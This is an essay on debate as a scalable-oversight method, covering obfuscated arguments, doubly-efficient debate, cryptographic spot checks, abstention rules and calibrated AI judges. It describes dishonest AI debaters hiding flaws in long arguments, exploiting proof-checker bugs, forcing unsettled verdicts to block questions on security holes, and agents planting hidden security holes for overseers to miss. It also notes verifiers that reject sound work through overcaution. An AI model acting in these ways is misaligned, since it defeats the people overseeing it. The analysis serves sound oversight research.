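A debater trained to win may also look for bugs in the checker. According to Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Lean has had a soundness bug, and people should run some tests on AI-written Lean code before relying on it. Checking each proof with a second, independently written program would make a bug harder to exploit.

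Many questions have no formal version. Even in mathematics, only about 45% of the 722 papers that OpenAI released in October 2026 came with any Lean code. For software, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code in 123 open-source libraries. A debate about whether a program has a precisely defined property could therefore end with a proof. But no proof checker can decide whether a contract is fair or a medical study is well designed. In the iceberg debate, a proof checker could check the equations, but a person would have to judge whether the equations described the tub.

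### Debating a complete record of the work

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed doubly-efficient debate for tasks in which some steps need human judgement. One of their examples is a review of research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. The plan is to collect the studies, exclude any with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomised trials that measured final exam performance after at least six weeks, and combine the results statistically. Deciding whether a flaw is clear requires judgement, and a large review could need thousands of these decisions.

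The simplest version assumes that everyone would give the same answer to each question of judgement:

1. Alice carries out the plan and writes down every step. Where the plan calls for human judgement, she predicts what a person would say.
2. Bob goes through the record and points to a step that he thinks is wrong, along with the earlier steps it depends on.
3. The judge checks only that step, which takes at most one human judgement. Alice wins if the step is correct, and Bob wins if it isn't.

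If Alice's conclusion is false, her record must contain a wrong step, and an honest Bob can find it by checking every step. If every step is correct, Bob has no error to point to. The honest debater therefore always wins, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. For a task of T steps, the honest debater's work grows only slightly faster than T (in proportion to T log T), and only one human judgement is needed, however long the task is. The rules also work if Alice has to come up with the plan herself. She writes it out with a justification for each part, and Bob can challenge the justifications too.

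After training, the two systems still debate each new question, but without human judgements. Users trust Alice's output unless Bob points to a flaw.

Both 1,024-step arguments get the right verdict after a single ruling. Bob couldn't find the false leaf in earlier sections, but he can here because the protocol assumes that he can predict a person's verdict on any leaf and has time to do so for all 1,024. The judge has less to do because the honest debater checks every leaf. The honest debater must therefore be able to carry out the whole human-judgeable procedure, so the guarantee no longer helps with a trillion leaves.

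Bob's predictions must also be very accurate. If he misjudges 1% of leaves, he will suspect about ten true leaves as well as the false one. If he then picks a suspect at random, he will win only about one debate in ten. He can improve his chances by thinking harder about those 11 leaves. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether the theory can be extended to debaters who predict human judgement only approximately, and to judges who are wrong about some questions. If people reliably accept a certain kind of false claim, Bob gains nothing by pointing to one.

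### When people disagree about a step

The main version of doubly-efficient debate allows for people to disagree about an answer. Alice gives the probability that a randomly chosen person would answer yes, such as a 75% chance that they would say a particular study is clearly flawed. The debaters then need to settle on one answer that neither can choose. Each asks a copy of the other for a random number between 0 and 1. They add the two numbers, drop any whole-number part and record a yes if the result is 0.75 or less. As long as at least one of the numbers is really random, the recorded answer is yes 75% of the time.

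Bob can stop the debate at any step. The judge then puts the disputed question to many people, and Alice loses if the share who say yes is too far from her figure. Under these rules, an honest Alice wins at least 60% of debates, and a dishonest one at most 40%. Researchers can widen this gap by repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict, which would be right about 95% of the time with about 65 debates.

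The number of people the judge must ask depends on K, which measures how much small errors in these probabilities can affect the final result. For example, if every probability is off by up to 0.1 percentage points, the chance that the final answer is yes can be off by up to K times as much. K is small when the task is to average many people's answers, but large when it is to find whether the number of yes answers is odd or even, because changing any one answer changes the result.

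The number of people grows with the square of K but not with the length of the task. Even for K = 1, the paper's formula requires about 20 million answers to the disputed question, because the judge has to detect an error of one part in 600. An ordinary poll would still need about 350,000 answers to estimate a proportion that precisely. The theory is meant to show how this number grows, and the paper recommends trusting the constants in a Lean version of the proof over the printed ones.

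The 1,024-step arguments are among the worst cases because every step has to be right. If each leaf has an extra 0.01% chance of being judged false, the chance that all 1,024 pass falls by almost 10 percentage points, so K is about 1,000 and its square is about a million. Asking people about every leaf would take far less work. The protocol saves human judgements only if K is much smaller than the square root of the number of steps, which is 32 here.

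### A shortcut that brings the problem back

The main limit on doubly-efficient debate is how much work the honest debater must do. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers models that can solve a problem in far fewer steps than people would need to check the answer. For instance, a model might compress patterns from a huge dataset into a quick rule of thumb during training. A human-checkable version of its reasoning may be far too long to write out if it involves going back through the whole dataset.

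Alice could write out only her short version, then expand whichever step Bob disputes into steps that people can judge. If her version has 1,000 steps and each expands into 1,000 more, the fully expanded argument would have a million steps, but the debaters would need to write only 2,000.

This shortcut works if Bob knows which of the 1,000 steps is wrong. But Alice can include answers to questions that neither of them can answer quickly, such as whether RSA-2048 has a prime factor in each of 1,000 ranges. Bob then has to guess which step to expand, which is the original problem of obfuscated arguments. Requiring the complete record avoids this problem, but it also rules out true answers that are practical to argue for only with the shortcut.

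### Proofs without an opponent

Doubly-efficient debate requires an honest debater who can find the opponent's mistakes. Chen and colleagues show that a single AI system needs no opponent if its procedure tolerates some wrong answers from humans. They call a procedure ε-robust if its result stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the human answers are wrong.

The version that uses the fewest human answers has three steps:

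1. The AI system carries out the procedure and lists every question of judgement with its predicted answer. It then publishes a short cryptographic fingerprint of the list, which lets it reveal any entry later but prevents it from changing one unnoticed.
2. It gives a short cryptographic proof that it knows a list with this fingerprint, and that the procedure produces the claimed result if the answers on the list are right.
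3. A verifier picks entries at random. The system reveals them, and people check the answers.

If more than a fraction ε of the answers are wrong, each random check has more than an ε chance of finding a wrong one, so the number of checks needed is on the order of 1/ε. When ε is 1%, 299 checks give at least a 95% chance of finding a mistake, however long the list is. In the earlier example, where 66 of 99 papers support an assumption, at least 17 answers would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, and 16 random checks would give at least a 95% chance of finding one of them.

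People could make the same spot checks on an argument written out in full, but the cryptography means the verifier doesn't have to read the list or repeat the calculation. However, this version is secure only if the AI system can't break the cryptography. Chen and colleagues also have versions that are secure against a system with unlimited computing power, but they require more communication. If some questions depend on earlier answers, those versions also need more human checks, roughly in proportion to the number of layers of questions. The caffeine review might have two layers, because people would assess a study's design only after agreeing that the study was relevant.

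For the true 1,024-step argument, ε would have to be less than 1/1,024, so the method saves nothing. The sensitivity protocol excludes this same class of arguments.

### Why fragile procedures need so many checks

Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024) proved in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* that no single-prover method can avoid this for every procedure. They studied procedures that question an oracle, a source of answers that nobody can see inside. Its answers are random, but the same question always gets the same answer. For some procedures of t steps, the verifier must ask the oracle a number of questions proportional to t, so checking saves at most a constant factor over running the whole procedure. This holds even if the prover and verifier exchange many messages, and even if the proof only has to be secure against provers with limited computing power.

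For example, suppose someone has tossed a coin 1,024 times, and the question is whether the number of heads was even. A dishonest prover can change one result in the list and then behave exactly as an honest prover would if that result were real. The verifier can notice only by asking about the changed toss, so they must ask about nearly all the tosses, just as with the leaves of the false 1,024-step argument.

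Human judgement is not random, so a method that exploited its patterns could still do better. In an example from Chen and colleagues, the answers all come from a polynomial of low degree. One check at a random point is then enough, because two different polynomials of low degree agree at very few points. A database can be encoded this way, but each encoded entry may depend on every original entry, so the verifier needs a trusted source to compute it, and a person could not answer an encoded combination of a thousand questions.

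Debate escapes the impossibility result by assuming an honest opponent, and Chen and colleagues do so by assuming robustness. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) describes a third way, in which whoever answers a question digitally signs the answer. Anyone can check the signature, but only the signer can produce it. The AI system collects the signed answers and gives a short proof that they lead to its conclusion. This method needs no opponent, and the conclusion may depend on every answer.

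This form accepts the true 1,024-step argument, but people must first answer and sign all 1,024 questions. In the other forms, the AI system predicts most of the answers and people check only a few. Signatures therefore make more sense for laboratory measurements or database entries, which a machine can sign easily, or for answers that many arguments will reuse. They also require trust in the signer, because the false argument passes if a person mistakenly signs the false leaf as true.

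### What experts know but cannot lay out

Apart from formal proofs, all of these forms need steps that people can judge, and the honest system must be able to go through every step. Barnes and Christiano describe experts who are rightly 90% confident in an answer but often could not write down such an argument in a reasonable time.

One reply is that arguments people can check, given enough time, cover most of what matters in practice. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that problems whose solutions people could verify in this way are arguably the most important for safety. These include cases where an AI system proposes a plan and argues, perhaps at great length, that it will work. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* adds that a human-checkable version of an argument should always exist in principle, because the AI system's reasoning and human judgement are both computations. By the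 extended Church–Turing thesis, any computation can be translated into another form with only a polynomial increase in the number of steps.

The same post says that a polynomial increase can be too large. Suppose the human-checkable version takes the square of the number of steps the AI system needs. A 1,000-step solution becomes a million steps, which a system writing a thousand steps per second can finish in about 17 minutes. A million-step solution becomes a trillion steps, which takes about 32 years. The reply therefore holds for problems that a model solves with a little reasoning, but may fail for harder ones.

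The physics debates from 2020 support the reply more than one might expect. The complete honest arguments would have had about 60 claims each, which is short enough to write out. Barnes and Christiano saw no easy way to find the flaws in the dishonest arguments except by looking over every claim, but a judge could do that for arguments this short. The judge's accuracy would be a bigger problem than the arguments' length, so for questions like these, better judges or second opinions would extend debate's range more than a new protocol would.

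Knowledge learned from many examples is a harder case for this remedy. Suppose a model has learned from medical scans that a certain faint shadow is harmless, but it can't explain why. The records contain 10,000 scans with this shadow, and 9,800 of those patients stayed healthy. The honest debater can claim that the shadow is harmless at least 90% of the time. If that claim is false, more than 800 of the records must be wrong, so a layperson who checks 36 of them at random has at least a 95% chance of finding an error.

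But this works only if people can see the shadow. If the model relies on a pattern they can't see, they can't judge which of the old scans resemble the new one. They could check how often the model's past diagnoses were right, but both debaters are copies of that model and can cite the same record. The record shows that the model is usually right, but not which of the two answers is its own diagnosis. A separate diagnostic program, fixed before the debate, would avoid this problem because both debaters would have to accept its output.

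Translation is easier to check than it first appears. In the comments on *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, one reader worried about models that learn a language from untranslated text, but thought it might be hard to construct a lie about the meaning that didn't soon contradict itself. Suppose a dishonest debater swaps the words for "left" and "right". Most sentences will still make sense, but in the translated text most people will write with their left hand. If the debaters agree on the other words, the judge can check for the swap by sampling sentences about writing. Each sentence is weak evidence, but the conclusion doesn't depend on any particular one.

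Research advice has neither of these advantages. An experienced scientist may be 90% sure that one of two projects is more promising, based on many earlier projects that each differed in important ways. It may have taken years to find out whether those projects succeeded, and nobody knows what would have happened with the alternatives. A layperson could check facts about each project, but not whether it resembled the new ones in the ways that matter. An AI system might have the same kind of knowledge and be right just as often, but an honest debater could not use that knowledge to win under any of these rules.

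## Declaring a question unsettled

An honest debater may be right and still have no argument that the judge can check. The judge could then declare the question unsettled instead of picking a winner. A 2023 research update from Anthropic lists this option among the defining features of a debate agenda from Anthropic and New York University. If neither side presents a complete, convincing case, the debate goes undecided, so an obfuscated argument cannot force the judge into a decision. The option was left out of the update's experiments for simplicity.

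### Abstentions, draws and default answers

Calling a question "not settled" can mean that the judge abstains, that the debaters draw and both score nothing, or that people act on a default answer until somebody establishes another. All three could happen at once in a debate about whether a hospital should install a new program, with the judge abstaining, neither debater scoring, and the hospital keeping its old program. Designers can choose each outcome separately, so they could let the judge abstain and still take a point from the debater who recommended the program.

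The effect of a default rule can easily look like the judge's own caution. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) examined 33 claims for which an automated fact-checker returned "not enough information". In 15 cases, the AI judge had declined to decide. In the other 18, it had reached a verdict, but a rule in the system overrode it. Across ten judges, the rules removed a correct verdict more than twice as often as they produced one. This was not visible in the system's overall accuracy, which made the judge appear to abstain too often. Anyone testing a debate with a burden of proof would likewise need to record the judge's opinion before applying the rule.

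A judge may also abstain for different reasons. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) separates insufficient evidence from conflicting evidence. If the only objection to a 1,024-step argument is that it hides a mistake, the evidence is insufficient, and more checking might settle the question. In the Bernoulli debate, the evidence conflicted, and the judge might do better to accept the short argument about perpetual motion than to abstain.

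### What an unsettled debate is worth

Suppose the proponent scores +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and u for an unsettled debate, and the objector's score is the negative of the proponent's. Suppose also that a debate ends unsettled whenever the proponent's argument is too long to check and the objector says so.

| The proponent's argument | u = −1 | u = 0 | u = +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and short | +1 | +1 | +1 |
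| True, with 1,024 steps | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| False, with a flaw the objector can show | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| False, with one hidden flaw in 1,024 steps | −1 | 0 | +1 |

Setting u to −1 gives the strict form of burden-shifting, in which a debater with a complex true answer loses. Setting it to +1 restores the 2019 default, under which a debater can win by obfuscating. A value of 0 leaves both problems partly in place, because a debater with a false answer can still escape a loss by obfuscating and a debater with a complex true answer gets no reward.

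In their account of the 2019 research, Barnes and colleagues worried that a dishonest debater could force a draw through delay or confusion, and suspected that cross-examination might add new ways to do so. They also thought a debater could force one with an argument too long or confusing for either side.

One of their examples involves counting. Suppose both debaters know how many items in a huge list pass some test, but can count exactly only within blocks of about a thousand items and normally have to estimate for anything larger. The dishonest debater claims ten more than the true total and spreads the excess evenly each time the list is halved. After ten halvings there are 1,024 blocks with an average excess of about 0.01 each, so the claimed count is right for roughly 99% of them. The honest debater knows the total is wrong but can only guess where. Under the rules of the time, the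 dishonest debater would usually have won, so a draw would be an improvement, but the dishonest debater would still avoid a loss.

No value of u removes the incentive to leave debates unsettled. If the proponent would win a settled debate with probability p, their expected score from settling it is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. They prefer to leave it unsettled when this is less than u, or equivalently when p is below (1 + u)/2. The objector's score is the negative of the proponent's, so the objector prefers to leave it unsettled when p is above that threshold. With u = 0, whichever side is more likely to lose prefers an unsettled debate. With u = −0.5, the proponent prefers one only if their chance of winning is below 25%, and the objector prefers one whenever the proponent's chance is above 25%.

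Designers could instead penalize both sides when a debate ends unsettled. If each loses half a point, both prefer a verdict when the proponent's chance of winning is between 25% and 75%. A debater who is sure to lose still prefers an unsettled debate unless the penalty is as large as the one for losing. But a penalty that large punishes an honest debater who can't settle a complex question as heavily as a liar. Penalizing both sides also gives them a shared interest in reaching some verdict. Since they are copies of one model, they might learn to let one side concede, whether or not that side is right.

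A judge who checks one random step gives the honest debater a small advantage. The proponent of the true 1,024-step argument earns u. The proponent of the false one earns u in 1,023 debates out of 1,024 and −1 in the other, so the honest debater earns (1 + u)/1,024 more per debate on average. This advantage is 0 at u = −1, about 0.001 points at u = 0 and about 0.002 at u = +1. Raising u increases what the dishonest debater loses when the check finds the flaw, but it also increases what they earn in every debate where the check misses it.

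A debate system can include something like a draw even if the judge must choose an answer. In Anthropic's experiments, each debater's reward depended on the logarithm of the odds the judge gave their answer over the other. A dishonest debater facing a judge who was 90% sure of the right answer would score about −2.2. The debater could raise that score to 0 by confusing the judge until both answers seemed equally likely, without persuading the judge of anything false.

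### What the model learns from unsettled questions

Under a training method like the one in the MATS experiment, if all eight attempts at a question end unsettled, they all get the same reward, u. None is above the average, so the model learns nothing from the question, whatever the value of u.

The value of u matters a great deal when only some attempts go unsettled. Suppose the model gives a false answer eight times. Four attempts use a simple argument and lose, while four use an obfuscated argument and go unsettled. With u = 0 the average score is −0.5, so training reinforces the obfuscated attempts, which score above it. A true answer with a 1,024-step argument would also have earned 0. Training would then steer the model away from false answers that the objector can expose, but not towards true ones.

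The model's answers to questions that never get settled depend on how it generalises from those that do. It might learn to answer truthfully everywhere, or to answer truthfully when a short argument exists and give whatever answer sounds plausible otherwise. Both policies receive the same reward in training. The settled questions are also not a random sample, since they are the ones with short or robust arguments, and a capable model can probably identify them.

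Researchers could test for this with questions whose answers they know but which debate cannot settle. They would give no reward for these questions during training and then measure how often the model answered them correctly. A good result would be encouraging, but the model might behave differently on questions where it could tell that nobody knew the answer.

Learning nothing from a question may be better than learning from a wrong verdict. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026), Lechner, Pathak and colleagues study debaters who see the judge's verdicts but not the true answers. For any number d above 1, they construct a problem on which the best learner makes at most d mistakes if every verdict is reliable. If k verdicts may be wrong, any learner can be forced to make a number of mistakes proportional to d times k. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees an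 answer after each prediction, k wrong answers add roughly k mistakes plus a term that grows more slowly. A wrong verdict in a debate can therefore cause several times as many mistakes as a wrong answer in ordinary online learning.

This suggests that a judge should abstain when a verdict would be little better than a guess. The theory allows only yes-or-no verdicts, though, so it does not show how well debaters would learn if the judge abstained often. It does show that on some problems, debaters who each try to win never learn the answer, even though they would make only a fixed number of mistakes if they cooperated to get useful verdicts. An objector who blocks every informative debate might similarly prevent learning.

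### Answering fewer questions to make fewer mistakes

Suppose a judge faces 1,000 questions. Short arguments are available for 500 of them, and the judge gets 98% of these right. Another 300 need longer arguments, and the judge gets 90% of these right. The last 200 have only arguments like the two with 1,024 steps, so the judge gets only 50% of these right.

| The judge abstains on | Questions answered | Right | Wrong | Error rate among answers |
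|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000 | 860 | 140 | 14% |
| The last 200 | 800 | 760 | 40 | 5% |
| The last 500 | 500 | 490 | 10 | 2% |

Abstaining on the last 200 questions avoids 100 mistakes and gives up 100 right answers that the judge reached by luck. Abstaining on another 300 avoids only 30 more mistakes and gives up 270 more right answers. Whether these further abstentions are worthwhile depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

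The table assumes that the difficulty of the questions determines which ones go unanswered, but a debater who can cause abstention also affects this. Of the 800 questions in the middle row, the dishonest debater is losing 760 and winning 40. Suppose they can confuse the judge into abstaining in half of the debates they are losing. That leaves 380 right answers and the same 40 wrong ones, so the error rate rises from 5% to 9.5% even though the judge has made no new mistakes. If they succeed in 90% of the debates they are losing, only 76 right answers remain, and more than a third of the answers are wrong.

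If the honest debater can also get half of their losing debates declared unsettled, 20 of the wrong answers disappear too. The error rate returns to 5%, but the judge now answers only 400 questions. Equal power to block therefore preserves accuracy but leaves more questions unanswered. The honest debater may have less power, however, because they can raise only objections they believe.

A dishonest debater who cares about particular questions could do more harm with far fewer abstentions. Suppose 20 of the 800 questions ask whether code written by the AI system has a security hole. Blocking all 20 lowers the share of questions answered from 80% to 78%, a change too small to notice in the totals. To catch this, researchers would have to track abstentions by subject and have experts examine a random sample of the unsettled questions. They would use a sample because reading a 1,024-step argument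 for each of the 200 hardest questions, at a minute per step, would take about 3,400 hours.

### Judges that are allowed to abstain

There is some evidence that judges need a third verdict. *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative* (2026) tested AI verifiers that review an AI agent's steps before the agent carries them out. In one setting, a verifier that could only accept or reject wrongly rejected 29 stretches of work, and gave a lack of evidence as its reason for 14 of them. With no way to answer "I can't tell", it rejected that work as wrong. Burden-shifting treats complex truths the same way.

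Judges that can declare a question unsettled may still reach a verdict without relevant evidence. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) replaced the relevant evidence for 300 claims with material about other claims. A judge with 9 billion parameters still reached a verdict on 43 of the claims and was correct on 27, while one with 27 billion reached a verdict on 21 and was correct on 17. Since most of these verdicts were correct, the judges may have been relying on information from their training. Such verdicts would be much less reliable in a debate about something that training didn't cover.

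*Cherry-pick Override* also found that AI judges underuse the verdicts "insufficient" and "conflicting". The judges could tell the two apart fairly well, choosing "insufficient" for 69% of the claims with insufficient evidence and "conflicting" for 77% of those with conflicting evidence. A judge can be confident in an answer even though the evidence conflicts on a point the answer depends on. A rule that makes the judge abstain only when its confidence is low will miss such cases, and it would also miss the false 1,024-step argument if ten successful spot checks had made the judge confident.

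The MATS experiment of July 2026 is the closest test to debate training as the designers of debate intend it. The critic trained against a judge that could choose from three verdicts, and it learned to get correct solutions rejected despite the third verdict. The team was unsure whether it had defined the verdicts well for this setting, and thought that changing the definitions might reduce the problem. It had not run enough comparisons to show what each part of the set-up contributed, so the effect of the third verdict is unknown.

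### Guarantees about the remaining errors

Statistical methods can limit how often a judge is wrong when it does answer. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), Badshah, Emami and Sajjad have an AI judge decide whether another model's answer to a factual question is correct. If the judge is confident enough, its verdict stands. Otherwise, it searches the web and tries again, abstaining if it is still unsure.

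The method sets the two confidence thresholds using questions with known answers. For each possible pair of thresholds, it counts the verdicts the judge would have given and how many were wrong, then calculates an upper limit on the true error rate. For instance, 59 verdicts with no mistakes, or 93 with one, are enough to say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5%. It then chooses the thresholds that let the judge answer the most questions while keeping this limit below the target.

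On general-knowledge questions with a target error rate of 20%, one judge settled about 45% of cases without searching. In a real system, the unsettled cases would go to people, but the experiments left them out.

Such a guarantee holds only if new questions come from the same source as the ones used to set the thresholds. A dishonest debater would look for arguments that differ from the ones in those questions and make the judge confident in a wrong answer. The experiments did not include such a debater.

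An AI judge's confidence can become a less useful guide even without an adversary. In *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026), Li, Zhou and colleagues asked AI judges to pick the response that people preferred from 5, 10 or 20 candidates. They measured how often higher confidence went with lower agreement with people, on a scale where 0 is ideal and about 0.5 is no better than random. For one judge choosing among summaries, the score rose from 0.14 with 5 candidates to 0.34 with 20.

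The proposed solution is to narrow the candidates to a shortlist, then let the judge choose from it, abstain or pass the case to a stronger model. If the shortlist contains the preferred response 90% of the time and the judge then chooses correctly 90% of the time, the judge picks the preferred response in at least 81% of the cases it decides. Passing a case on helps when the stronger model knows more, but it would not help with the 1,024-step arguments unless that model could also read far more steps. This method, too, assumes that new cases resemble old ones, and nobody was trying to mislead the judge.

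Overman and Bayati tested their method against an adversary in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026). An AI agent wrote three fixes for each of 300 real software problems. Half the time, on average, the experimenters told it to hide a security hole in its most thorough fix. The least thorough fix never had a planted hole and served as the default. Ten weaker AI overseers, each able to see only a few of the project's files, scored every fix. The system favoured the default more strongly whenever it had recently let a hole through.

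| Policy | Chosen fixes with a planted hole | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always use the default | 0% | 12.0% |
| Allow holes in 5% of fixes | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Allow holes in 20% of fixes | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| Always use the most thorough fix | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The guarantee does not require new cases to resemble old ones, so it still holds if an opponent changes tactics. But it greatly limited performance here, since the system with the 5% target solved only about seven more problems than it would have by always using the default. The system also has to find out soon after each choice whether it caused harm, and people cannot do that on the questions debate is meant for. The guarantee covers the average rate of harm over time, and Overman and Bayati say the method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes. The agent in this test followed instructions to plant holes but never learned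 from which ones the overseers caught, so it was a weaker opponent than a debater trained to win.

### When a decision cannot wait

An unsettled verdict is most useful when doing nothing is safe. The safety case from UK AISI describes an AI agent that does research in an isolated data centre for perhaps 12 hours and then sends out a paper. Developers use the paper only if it is judged true in each of several debates. If they reject a good paper, they lose half a day of computing.

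Suppose a paper must pass ten debates. A sound paper that passes each one 95% of the time passes all ten about 60% of the time, while a flawed paper that passes each one 50% of the time passes all ten about 0.1% of the time. But a paper whose flaw escapes notice in 1,023 debates out of 1,024 passes all ten 99% of the time. Treating unsettled debates as failures would stop that paper from passing, along with every sound paper that depends on an equally long argument.

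When a question is declared unsettled, the developers could often ask for a different paper or plan. UK AISI suggests having systems generate many candidate actions in high-stakes settings to reduce the harm from errors. This could also make unsettled verdicts less of a problem. If nobody can check a complicated design for a bridge, an engineer can ask for a simpler one. But an engineer who needs to know whether an existing bridge is about to collapse has no simpler version to ask for.

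In the comments on Anthropic's update, its author says that letting the judge abstain makes winning harder for both dishonest and honest debaters, but accepts this because debate already assumes that honesty has an advantage. The author is less sure that abstention is necessary where average performance matters and a few mistakes do little damage. Abstention is more useful where a single wrong answer could be disastrous, as long as waiting would not be.

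Sometimes waiting has consequences of its own. Suppose a dam operator must decide whether to release water before a storm. Releasing it would cost nearby farmers £1 million, and an overflow would cost £50 million. If the debate about the storm goes unsettled, the gates stay closed by default. But if the chance of an overflow, based on past records, is 10%, keeping them closed has an expected cost of £5 million, compared with £1 million for opening them. The sensible default is to open the gates whenever the chance is above 2%. Overman and Bayati faced a milder form of this problem in text-based games that had no "do nothing" option, where they used the action with the fewest ethical violations as the default.

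A fixed default also changes what a dishonest debater needs to achieve. *When the Judge Should Not Decide* (2026) notes that the damage a poor judge can do depends on how its verdicts are used. A judge that agrees with the correct choice only 60% of the time is harmless if it can only break ties between acceptable answers, but dangerous if it can overturn a correct consensus. A default limits the judge's power in a similar way, because a false argument has to be convincing before it changes anything. But a debater who wants the gates to stay closed doesn't need to convince anybody, because they stay closed if the debate ends unsettled, even if it is scored as a draw.
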